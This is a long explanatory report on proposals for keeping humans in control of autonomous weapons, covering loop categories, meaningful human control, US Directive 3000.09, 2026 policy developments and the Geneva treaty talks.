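# Keeping humans in control of autonomous weapons: the proposed approaches and how each is meant to work

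## What human control of an autonomous weapon means, and the proposed ways to keep it

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A person switches it on and usually sets the area it will search and the kind of object it will attack, but nobody approves the particular tank, boat or building that it hits. Selecting a target and applying force to it are a weapon's critical functions. The debate about human control is mostly about who performs these functions and when.

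Simple autonomous weapons have been around for a long time. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defences that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft by themselves while a person supervises, because the warning can be too short for anyone to approve each shot. The newer worry is about weapons that search for targets on land, where there are civilians. Officers, engineers and campaigners have proposed several ways to keep people in control of these weapons. Some proposals would limit where the weapon may fight, and some would give its operator better information or a better radio link. Others would have people make their decisions beforehand, because no one can approve each attack.

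### Which weapons count

The definition above is close to the one the Pentagon adopted in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared that text with the 2023 revision and found that the revision preserved the definition. The new text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person.

In Geneva, a United Nations group of governmental experts has been drafting its own definition, and its members have disagreed over which verbs to include. The chair's 2025 draft covered weapons that "select and engage" targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter that follows the talks, reported that a third verb, "identify", was one of the most debated issues of the week. The verb is back in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft. Adding a verb can narrow the definition, because a weapon must then perform another function on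 its own to count. A government might argue that its drone falls outside the definition because an officer had already specified "armoured vehicles". The chair ruled out that argument at the group's closing session in 2026, saying that a system that picks its own objects from within a category of targets still counts as autonomous, according to the United Nations transcript.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if its pilot does little of the flying by hand, because a person at a control station watches the video, picks the target and fires. A system that only recommends targets is not one either. Outlook India (2026) reported that Israel describes its military's data-processing tools this way, saying that they help analysts cross-reference intelligence, while analysts identify the targets, officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. Whether those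 people have the time and knowledge to disagree with the tool is a serious question, but it is separate from whether the tool is an autonomous weapon.

Human control is hardest to judge when a person aims a weapon and software completes the attack. Ukraine's defence ministry has described interceptor drones that guide themselves after an operator selects an incoming drone and gives the command to engage. These are not autonomous weapons, because a person selects the target. The case is less clear for the Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised by Outlook India, found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that an onboard computer then appeared to choose the specific object to hit, probably the propane tanks. The finding rests on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and recovered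 wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed it. If the target was the station, people chose it and the software only refined the aim, but if the target was a tank, the software chose it. The definition doesn't specify how precisely to describe a target, and a military that wants to claim human control has an incentive to describe it broadly.

### One attack, step by step

Military writers call the sequence from finding a target to assessing the damage the "kill chain". In a hypothetical attack on a rocket launcher parked beside a road, a sensor first detects a warm object. Software or a person identifies it as a launcher and tracks it. A person or software then selects it as the target, and a weapon goes towards it. Afterwards, someone checks the result and decides whether to attack again.

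People usually describe the human role by its position relative to this loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person authorises that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises or supervises the attack.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
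| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before launch | Commander sets the mission and the area | Commander sets target type, area and time limit, then activates the weapon | Commander sets target type, area and time limit, then activates the weapon |
| Detection and identification | Software may flag the launcher, and the operator checks it | Software classifies the launcher while a supervisor watches | Software classifies the launcher |
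| Selection | Operator chooses the launcher or accepts a recommendation | Software chooses, and the supervisor can object | Software chooses |
| Application of force | Nothing happens until the operator authorises it | The weapon attacks unless the supervisor stops it | The weapon attacks |
| Flight to the target | Operator can abort, if the weapon and the link allow it | Supervisor can abort, if the weapon and the link allow it | Nobody can abort |
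| Damage assessment | Operator decides whether to attack again | Supervisor decides whether to let the weapon continue | People learn the result later and can change only the next mission |

The row on the application of force matters most because it determines what happens when the person does nothing. An operator in the loop who is slow, distracted or cut off loses the target, whereas the attack goes ahead if a supervisor on the loop fails to act for the same reasons.

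Even the last column begins with a human decision, so "a human is involved" is true of every weapon in the table and doesn't help distinguish them. The three labels are not agreed legal categories, and a weapon can move between them within hours, for instance when its operator changes a setting or loses the radio link.

### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the British campaign group Article 36. British ministers had told parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step and could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) tried to give the ministers' promise a concrete meaning by setting three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target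 area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. Second, a person must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the consequences.

The group applied these requirements to each attack. If every attack needs a new assessment of the target and its surroundings, a weapon that moves from one attack to the next on its own is no longer under human control, even if someone approved the whole mission. Article 36 (2016) later explained the concern. Under the laws of war, people must judge "attacks", but an attack can include several strikes on several objects and has no fixed limit. With enough autonomy in the weapon, a commander could call a week of strikes across a province one attack and judge it only once.

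The 2016 paper also added two elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and a chance to intervene in time. It argues that area and duration matter because a commander's approval is based on what the commander knows about the place. The larger the area and the longer the weapon operates there, the more can change after the approval. For example, people may walk in or the commander's aims may shift. Control therefore decreases as area and duration increase, if the surroundings are equally complex. A large patch of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small patch of town.

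Horowitz and Scharre, two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, looked at how soldiers control the weapons they already have and identified three components of that control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Third, designers have tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, well enough for effective control. In their example, a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on is in the loop but has no control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies wholly on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds, but has control because he or she knows the weapon and the situation and is making a judgment.

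The two accounts differ most over stopping an attack after it has begun. Another campaign group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had demanded in 2014 that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting any attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody could call off a projectile in flight until advanced modern weapons made it possible, and that fighters have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult. A definition that also rules out such old weapons does not identify what is new about autonomy. This argument seems right for rocks, shells and most missiles, which fly for a short time towards something a person chose. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches for hours and chooses its own target, which is the case where Article 36 asks for a way to intervene. The need for a way to abort therefore grows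 with the time between the last human decision and the impact.

Together, the two accounts give four criteria for human control: enough information, enough time to use it, the power to refuse or stop the attack, and an identifiable person who is accountable for it. Governments use other terms for the standard they accept. The American standard, in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve every attack.

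Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks Article 36's elements focus on the wrong things. She argues that the law already obliges attackers to gather information, that requiring a positive human action for each attack gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive, and that accountability comes too late to affect how the weapon behaves. She would look for control earlier, among the developers who set the software's limits and the planners who decide whether to use the weapon in a given place. Her objection about accountability goes too far, because a commander who expects to answer for the result has a reason to choose the weapon and the place with care. She is right that developers and planners make decisions that an operator with ten seconds cannot remake, but they cannot react to a bus that turns up after launch.

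### The decision-time test and four pressures on it

Decision time is the time between detecting a possible target and the last moment at which a human decision can still change what happens. For a person to control the attack at that stage, this must hold:

decision time > time to perceive + time to judge + time to transmit

Transmission includes both the picture coming in and the command going out. Trabucco opens her article with an invented case that illustrates the test. A drone alerts its operators that it has found enemy forces in a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, having received neither a yes nor a no, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die. The decision time was about fourteen seconds. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that the operator needs three seconds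 to take in the picture and ten to judge who is in the vehicle and who is nearby, and that transmission takes two. The total is fifteen seconds, which is longer than the decision time, so the operator never had control of this attack. The drone's settings made this worse because it requested authorisation, as if a human were in the loop, and then treated silence as consent.

Four pressures push weapons towards failing this test, and each acts on a different part of it.

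Faster attacks leave a person less time to decide. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said of air defence in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015) that the windows for engaging a target keep shrinking. In Israel's Iron Dome, a computer already works out where each incoming rocket will land and holds fire on those that will hit open ground. Still, a short window doesn't always rule out human control. A fighter pilot can exercise it in a few seconds because most of the judging has been done in advance, through briefings, training and the rules of engagement.

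The time an operator needs to perceive and judge grows with the number of targets. In another invented example, twenty drones approach within sixty seconds, the operator needs six seconds for each, and the link delay is two seconds. The operator can deal with nine, and nobody decides about the other eleven. People can also have too much to review in slow missions. *Designing Autonomous Systems for Warfighters* (Galdorisi, 2016) relays a complaint by a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that one Predator drone could collect enough video in a day to occupy nineteen analysts.

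When communications are lost, an operator's commands cannot reach the weapon. An enemy can cause this by jamming the radio link, much as Russian jamming of satellite navigation in eastern Ukraine reportedly caused Ukrainian drones to fall out of the sky. The weapon then returns, waits or carries on alone, depending on how it was designed. If it carries on, no one is supervising it, and the enemy can choose when this happens. But a drone that can navigate through jamming is not necessarily autonomous, since a person may already have selected its target.

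Opaque software makes an operator's judgement slower or less meaningful. *Designing Unmanned Systems for Military Use* (Galdorisi, 2017), by George Galdorisi, a retired naval aviator who worked at a US Navy systems centre, lists the questions that operators of highly autonomous systems keep asking: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? An operator who can't answer them may run out of time, or may give up and accept the machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. An operator who simply accepts the output can still pass the decision-time test, because agreeing is quick. The person with the light bulb also passes it easily. Passing the test is therefore necessary for control at the moment of attack, but far from sufficient.

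### Where the proposals came from

Much of the current menu goes back to the Third Offset Strategy, which Work set out in December 2015. An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's strength in one area with an advantage in another. In the 1950s the United States offset the Soviet army's numbers with battlefield nuclear weapons, and from the 1970s with precision-guided ones. By 2015 Russia and China were close to matching it in guided weapons, and the Pentagon looked to artificial intelligence and autonomy for a third advantage. Work named five building blocks:

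- Autonomous deep learning systems, for warning and for jobs that need faster than human reactions, such as missile and cyber defence.
- Human-machine collaboration, where a machine helps a person decide. His example was the F-35 pilot's helmet, which shows the pilot a computed picture of everything around the aircraft.
- Assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics, heads-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons.
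- Human-machine combat teaming, where people and unmanned systems fight together, as the Army's Apache helicopter does with the Gray Eagle drone.
- Network-enabled weapons that keep working under jamming and cyberattack.

Work called the weapons in the fifth block "semi-autonomous" when he introduced them and "autonomous" when he summed up a few minutes later. Galdorisi used "autonomous" in his list, published the following summer. The two terms differ in who selects the target. Work said that only humans should decide to use lethal force, but he made an exception for attacks at machine speed, when he wanted a machine that could protect people.

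Work also sketched how the five blocks would operate together. In his example, seven missiles fly at a group of ships, and one climbs high to observe how the ships defend themselves. It reports anything new to a learning machine, which proposes a change, and the mission commander adjusts the software of the next seven missiles. The commander makes changes between salvos but does not intervene during one. Work acknowledged that none of this had been shown to be effective. He expected the Pentagon to ask for about $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test the five blocks.

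Galdorisi discussed the strategy in his two articles and asked for less autonomy than its first and fifth blocks might suggest. He argued that armed unmanned systems should have "augmented intelligence" instead of full autonomy, meaning that the machine helps its operator but a person decides whether to fire. Before that decision, the machine should give the operator a "pros and cons" matrix. The 2017 article gives the example of a drone that has been following a suspected terrorist. The matrix might show how confident the system is that this is the right person, and whether that confidence comes from face, voice, behaviour or companions. It might also show the likely harm to relatives, associates and strangers, and what would follow from waiting. For tasks such as surveillance, he accepted a human on the loop. A Triton surveillance drone flying from San Francisco to Tokyo in about fifteen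 hours could send video only of the ships it meets, and alert its operator if one leaves the normal shipping lanes.

His evidence is thin. He relied on surveys and articles about drivers who wanted help from their cars without giving up control, and inferred that soldiers want the same. He reported no trial in which operators with the matrix made better decisions than operators without it. Trabucco gives one reason to doubt that they would, which is that an operator may respond differently to a 95 percent probability that the target is an enemy than to a 5 percent probability that it isn't, so the display's designer has some influence over the decision. The terrorist case is also an easy one for the decision-time test, because the operators have been watching the man and waiting for permission. An operator with only fourteen seconds to decide would get little help from a matrix with a dozen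 entries, and reading it might take most of that time.

### The six approaches

Four of the approaches discussed today have counterparts in Work's list. Human-machine teaming divides a task between people and machines that coordinate and hand work to each other. Intelligence augmentation uses AI to improve a person's perception and judgment while the person still decides, as in Galdorisi's matrix. Human-machine connectivity covers the data links and interfaces that let a person receive information from a weapon and command it. Machine-to-machine autonomy lets machines exchange data and coordinate directly, within limits that people set beforehand.

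The other two, which come from different sources, are adjusting requirements and agility in force structure. Adjusting requirements means changing what commanders demand of the weapon, the mission or the human role until the promised control is possible. It follows naturally from Article 36's argument about area and duration. Agility in force structure means changing the number, type and organisation of units, people and equipment. Work had insisted that new technology is no use without new organisation, though he was thinking more about winning battles than supervising weapons. In the hypothetical case of the twenty drones, two more operators would have covered all the drones if someone had divided up the targets.

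Teaming, augmentation and connectivity are mostly meant to keep a person in the loop by reducing the time it takes to perceive, judge or transmit. Adjusted requirements and machine-to-machine autonomy mostly move the human decision earlier, when there is time for it, but the person then decides with less information, before seeing the actual target. Force structure can serve either purpose.

| Approach | Main pressure it addresses | Where in the attack the person acts |
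| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusting requirements | Speed, lost communications | Before launch, by limiting target types, area and duration |
| Human-machine teaming | Number of targets | At the steps that people keep, usually selection and authorisation |
| Intelligence augmentation | Number of targets, opaque software | At authorisation, with help in seeing and judging |
| Human-machine connectivity | Lost communications | From detection until the last moment for an abort |
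| Machine-to-machine autonomy | Speed, number of targets | Before activation, by setting limits, and sometimes between salvos |
| Agility in force structure | Number of targets, lost communications | Before the fight, by placing enough people with authority close enough to decide, and then at authorisation |

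## What law and policy now require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general law of armed conflict applies to them. The United States also has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026. Neither the law nor the directive explicitly requires a person to approve every attack, although Pentagon officials sometimes talk as if the directive does.

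### The law of armed conflict

Three rules govern the conduct of an attack. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military. Well before any attack, Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires governments to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own directives.

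Distinction and proportionality require human judgment at different times. If the target is a rocket launcher parked beside a road, a commander can mostly settle distinction before launching the weapon, because a rocket launcher is a military object wherever it is. The software must still be able to recognise one. Recognising a combatant is much harder, since a man with a rifle may be a farmer, or may be surrendering. Proportionality depends on who is near the launcher when the weapon hits and how much destroying the launcher matters at that point in the battle. Someone has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, which have no common unit. A commander can still do this in advance if nobody is likely to be near the target, as on the open sea.

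The law requires attackers to keep taking precautions until impact, but only feasible ones, and nobody can feasibly abort a weapon that has no radio link. In that case, it is more useful to ask whether the commander should have chosen that weapon for that place.

Officers and lawyers disagree about how late the judgment of proportionality must come. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes British air chief marshal Brian Burridge, who thought the law expects the person at the end of the chain to make the last assessment. On that reading, most autonomous attacks near civilians would be unlawful. The American directive is looser. It requires lawful conduct and "appropriate care" from anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon, and the person who authorised it may have done so hours before the attack. According to the Turkish news site Anews, the International Committee of the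 Red Cross has warned that the behaviour of autonomous weapons is hard to predict and limit, which makes the rules protecting civilians harder to follow.

A weapons review can't resolve this disagreement. Reviewers can judge whether a weapon is lawful for its expected use, but they can't know who will be near the target when it is used, and they may have little time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That may be enough time to review another jammer, but it seems short for software that picks its own targets over a town.

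### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public version of Directive 3000.09, sets out American policy. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions, but not cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Covered weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. They must also stay within the time and area that the commanders and operators intended, or else stop or get further input.

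The directive then sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target. Any weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, including an "operator-supervised" one, which an operator can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable.

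The boundary depends heavily on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank doesn't, which matches the Geneva chair's view that naming a category doesn't select a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. The longer they search, the less the officer's original choice determines what they hit.

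The word "intended" matters too, because identical hardware can fall into different categories. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. An order might be enough to remove that step. To cover such cases, the directive treats a weapon that can work either way as autonomous for review purposes, and forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without fresh approval.

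| Intended use | Who selects the target | Senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Operator | No |
| Supervised defence of a staffed base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, objects only | Weapon, and the operator can stop it | No |
| Supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, objects only | Weapon, and the operator can stop it | No |
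| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as disabling electronics, against objects only | Weapon | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Weapon | Yes, before development and before fielding |

Senior review requires three top officials to approve the weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Before development, they check the design, including how it accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and they need a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check whether the Pentagon has demonstrated that commanders and operators can exercise judgment with this weapon, and whether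 engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A later version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially.

The exemptions for supervised defence fit the missile defences that many countries have used for decades. They cover only attacks on objects, so a gun that guards a base by selecting approaching people would need the full review, even with a supervisor watching. Exempt weapons must still meet the human judgment standard and pass testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive neither defines urgent need nor limits how long a waiver lasts.

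None of these rules requires a person in the loop. A weapon that searches an area and attacks what it finds can pass both reviews, provided officials think the commander who launches it can exercise enough judgment beforehand. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article on the 2012 version of the directive from the Washington think tank CSIS, the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author in 2015, led the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official and told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

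According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left "appropriate" open on purpose because the right level of judgment varies with the surroundings. This is a fair reason, since a ship under missile attack and a drone over a market shouldn't have the same rule. But the open wording also means that an outsider can hardly ever show that the level of judgment was too low in a particular case. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 text an inadequate response to the legal and ethical problems.

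It's hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. CSIS's article called it "incredibly rigorous", but the legal website Lawfare cites a Congressional Research Service report that said no weapon was publicly known to have gone through it as of 2019. The wider AI oversight that supports the review is weak. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's Responsible AI plan, and Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office report that found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts unfinished in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. These figures cover military AI in general, so they don't show that any weapon escaped review.

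### The 2026 memorandum

Trump ordered the update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to issue it and requires a review every year after that. The new text must fit the memorandum's general policy, which requires agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These two requirements can conflict. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervisor on the loop would satisfy that definition without approving anything. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't direct Hegseth to drop that standard either.

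Another clause prohibits companies from keeping the ability to prevent the use of an AI system that the forces depend on. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) recounts that earlier in the year the Pentagon retaliated against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to give up contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers can't set such terms, the limits have to come from the directive or from Congress.

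The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December 2026 no reliable report of a reissued directive had appeared, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version and any changes are unknown. A new directive may still have been signed without an announcement. In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the public learned of it only when Bloomberg reviewed a copy.

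According to the Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that doctrine describes a shift some planners expect, from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The passage is a forecast in a chapter on the future and does not authorize fielding a weapon. It still fits badly with the Pentagon's response to the story that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

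A defence official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that the directive states that an operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text contains no such rule. Perhaps the official meant only that someone activates the weapon.

Senator Ruben Gallego worries about the haste. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in host countries. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally's people so that the ally closes its bases to American forces. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the revision because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. Both men care about reliability, but a weapon that reliably hits what its software selects can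 still leave nobody time to object.

### The Senate's draft

Congress could put some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027, the annual bill that sets military policy, on 10 June 2026. By Liang's account, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds detail to it:

- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, with enough monitoring data to do so.
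- The weapon must have a way for people to intervene or end the attack, and a fail-safe that gives them manual control.
- It must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
- AI and autonomy may not make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so that a defense secretary couldn't abolish it alone. It would set up a collection of reports on failures and near misses.

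The requirements on supervision and intervention could change the most. Under the directive, the three officials may approve a weapon that nobody supervises after launch. The Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and dives at enemy radars, works this way. If Congress applied the draft's requirements strictly, a new weapon of that type might be unlawful to field without a reliable link to an operator, though much would depend on the final wording. NOTUS notes that the bill still doesn't specify what human judgment would involve, and Liang describes the bill as largely supportive of autonomous weapons.

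The draft is not law. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (17 November 2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, that the two parties were far apart on spending, and that Democrats were about to take over both chambers. The act apparently remained unsettled in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described doubts about whether the act would support a planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

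### The British debate

British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (1 June 2026). One official told the newspaper anonymously that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The report describes discussions, not an announced change of policy. Semafor added that other NATO countries are having similar debates.

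The official has a point about adversaries. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without a radio link. But Britain must follow the rules on distinction and proportionality even if its enemies ignore them, so the official's argument works only if British forces can follow those rules without a person choosing each target.

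A change in policy could also be easy to miss. A government could let weapons choose their own targets and still claim it had kept the ministers' old promise of human control, by arguing that a commander sets the area and the type of target.

### The Geneva talks

International negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. This seemed closer in 2026 than before, because government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, though they left open whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to turn those elements within a year into a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and controls others.

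The convention's members held their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. They did not agree to negotiate binding rules. According to Anews, they gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. The experts are expected to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. Procedural disputes took up so much of the conference that governments never held the formal review of the convention they had met for.

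The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block a proposal that has wide support. In October, 163 states in a United Nations General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favor of a treaty at the conference. But the United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" that keeps a treaty possible, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

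Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single government has a veto. They would probably get a treaty sooner there, but the countries building these weapons might not sign it. Until either route produces a treaty, the experts' elements bind nobody, and each government decides for itself how much human control existing law requires.

### Should a person have to approve each attack?

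*What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) gives three reasons to doubt the common assumption that human approval makes an attack safer. Jovana Davidovic, a University of Iowa philosopher who works on military ethics, shares the campaigners' aim of reducing civilian deaths.

Her first reason is that involving a person sometimes makes the weapon work less well. Ship defences must react faster than people can, and an operator may not be able to follow hundreds of drones as they exchange data and change course. If such a system hits the right targets more often without a person, keeping one involved is hard to justify on safety grounds.

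Second, an operator's approval can give only the illusion of control, even when there is plenty of time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. Davidovic imagines testers who wrongly distrust the software whenever something that looks like a school bus appears beside a real target. The developers remove the misleading detail from the display, and the testers then correctly agree with the software more often. Each such change improves the results but also makes agreement easier, until it's unclear what the operator contributes. This is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that every well-designed display defeats control. An operator who still catches the software's errors is contributing something, and developers can measure this by planting errors during tests.

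Her third reason is moral. Suppose an operator attacks a man because he wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a base. Davidovic sees no important moral difference between this and telling a defence system to attack anyone who meets the same conditions, if the information is equally good. The need for equally good information is the weak point in her argument, because an operator looking at one man can also see whether he has dropped the launcher or a child is beside him. The person who wrote the conditions that morning can't take these things into account unless the software checks for them too. Her argument is strongest for radars and for ships at sea, where the surroundings change less and few civilians are nearby.

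Whether a weapon "works better" alone also depends on which mistakes one counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software proposes 100 attacks, of which 90 are on lawful targets and 10 are errors. A person reviews them all, stops 8 of the errors and wrongly refuses 15 of the lawful attacks. The software alone is right 90 times, but with the person the system is right only 83 times (75 lawful attacks and 8 errors stopped). Judged by overall accuracy, the software does better alone, yet the person's review cuts wrongful attacks from 10 to 2. The law forbids attacks on civilians but doesn't oblige anyone to attack every lawful target, so the two kinds of mistake are not legally equal. The balance is different for a ship under missile attack, because 15 wrong refusals could sink it. Davidovic offers no trial results for either kind of case, so her first reason shows what could happen but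 not how often it does.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, accepts much of this criticism but thinks the Pentagon should instead stop asking whether a person is in the loop, partly because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car in front. The label also sets no minimum for how much the person must know or do. He would replace it with meaningful human control, which people would exercise at several stages, from development to the attack itself. This answers the objection about token approval but leaves open the hard question of how much control at an early stage can make up for having little at the end.

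Accountability is another reason to keep a person close to the decision. Campaigners fear that when software selects the target, nobody will answer for an unlawful killing. The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, never with the software. But blaming a person is fair only if they could have foreseen or prevented what happened. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike on something else. Requiring approval for each attack makes responsibility clearer, provided the operator had the time and information to refuse. Otherwise, it shifts the blame onto the most junior person involved.

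Supporters of the argument from dignity hold that a decision to kill a human being should come from someone who can understand what that means, so lowering a weapon's error rate with better software does not answer their objection. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Davidovic rejects this premise and thinks that the moral difference comes down to what works better. The argument gives no reason to require approval before a weapon shoots down a missile, which is partly why Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people and only restrict many of the others. It also doesn't support approval as a formality, because an operator who accepts a target without considering the person on the screen has not made the decision that the argument requires.

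## Adjusting requirements: limits on the weapon, the target and the place of use

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge its attacks without knowing which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that the commander must therefore assess every possible strike across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for any changes they could reasonably foresee. A commander might manage this for a weapon that may attack a single type of rocket launcher in one valley for twenty minutes, but nobody can do it for one that may attack any vehicle in a province for a week. A force can tighten the limits on targets, area and time until a commander can make the judgment, or it can change how much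 judgment its rules require.

### From a duty to a specification

An engineer can't build "human control", but can build a boundary that the weapon won't cross, a clock that shuts it down and a list of the objects it may attack. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorted such measures into limits on the weapon, control over its surroundings, and ways for a person to supervise and intervene. Engineers create the settings during design, and the commander fills them in for each mission. For the hunt for a rocket launcher, the result might look like this (all the values are invented):

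| Setting | What engineers build | What the commander enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target types | A profile of each permitted target, and a no-strike list | One model of launcher, and nothing within 500 metres of the clinic |
| Area | A boundary that the software compares with the weapon's position | 10 square km of valley |
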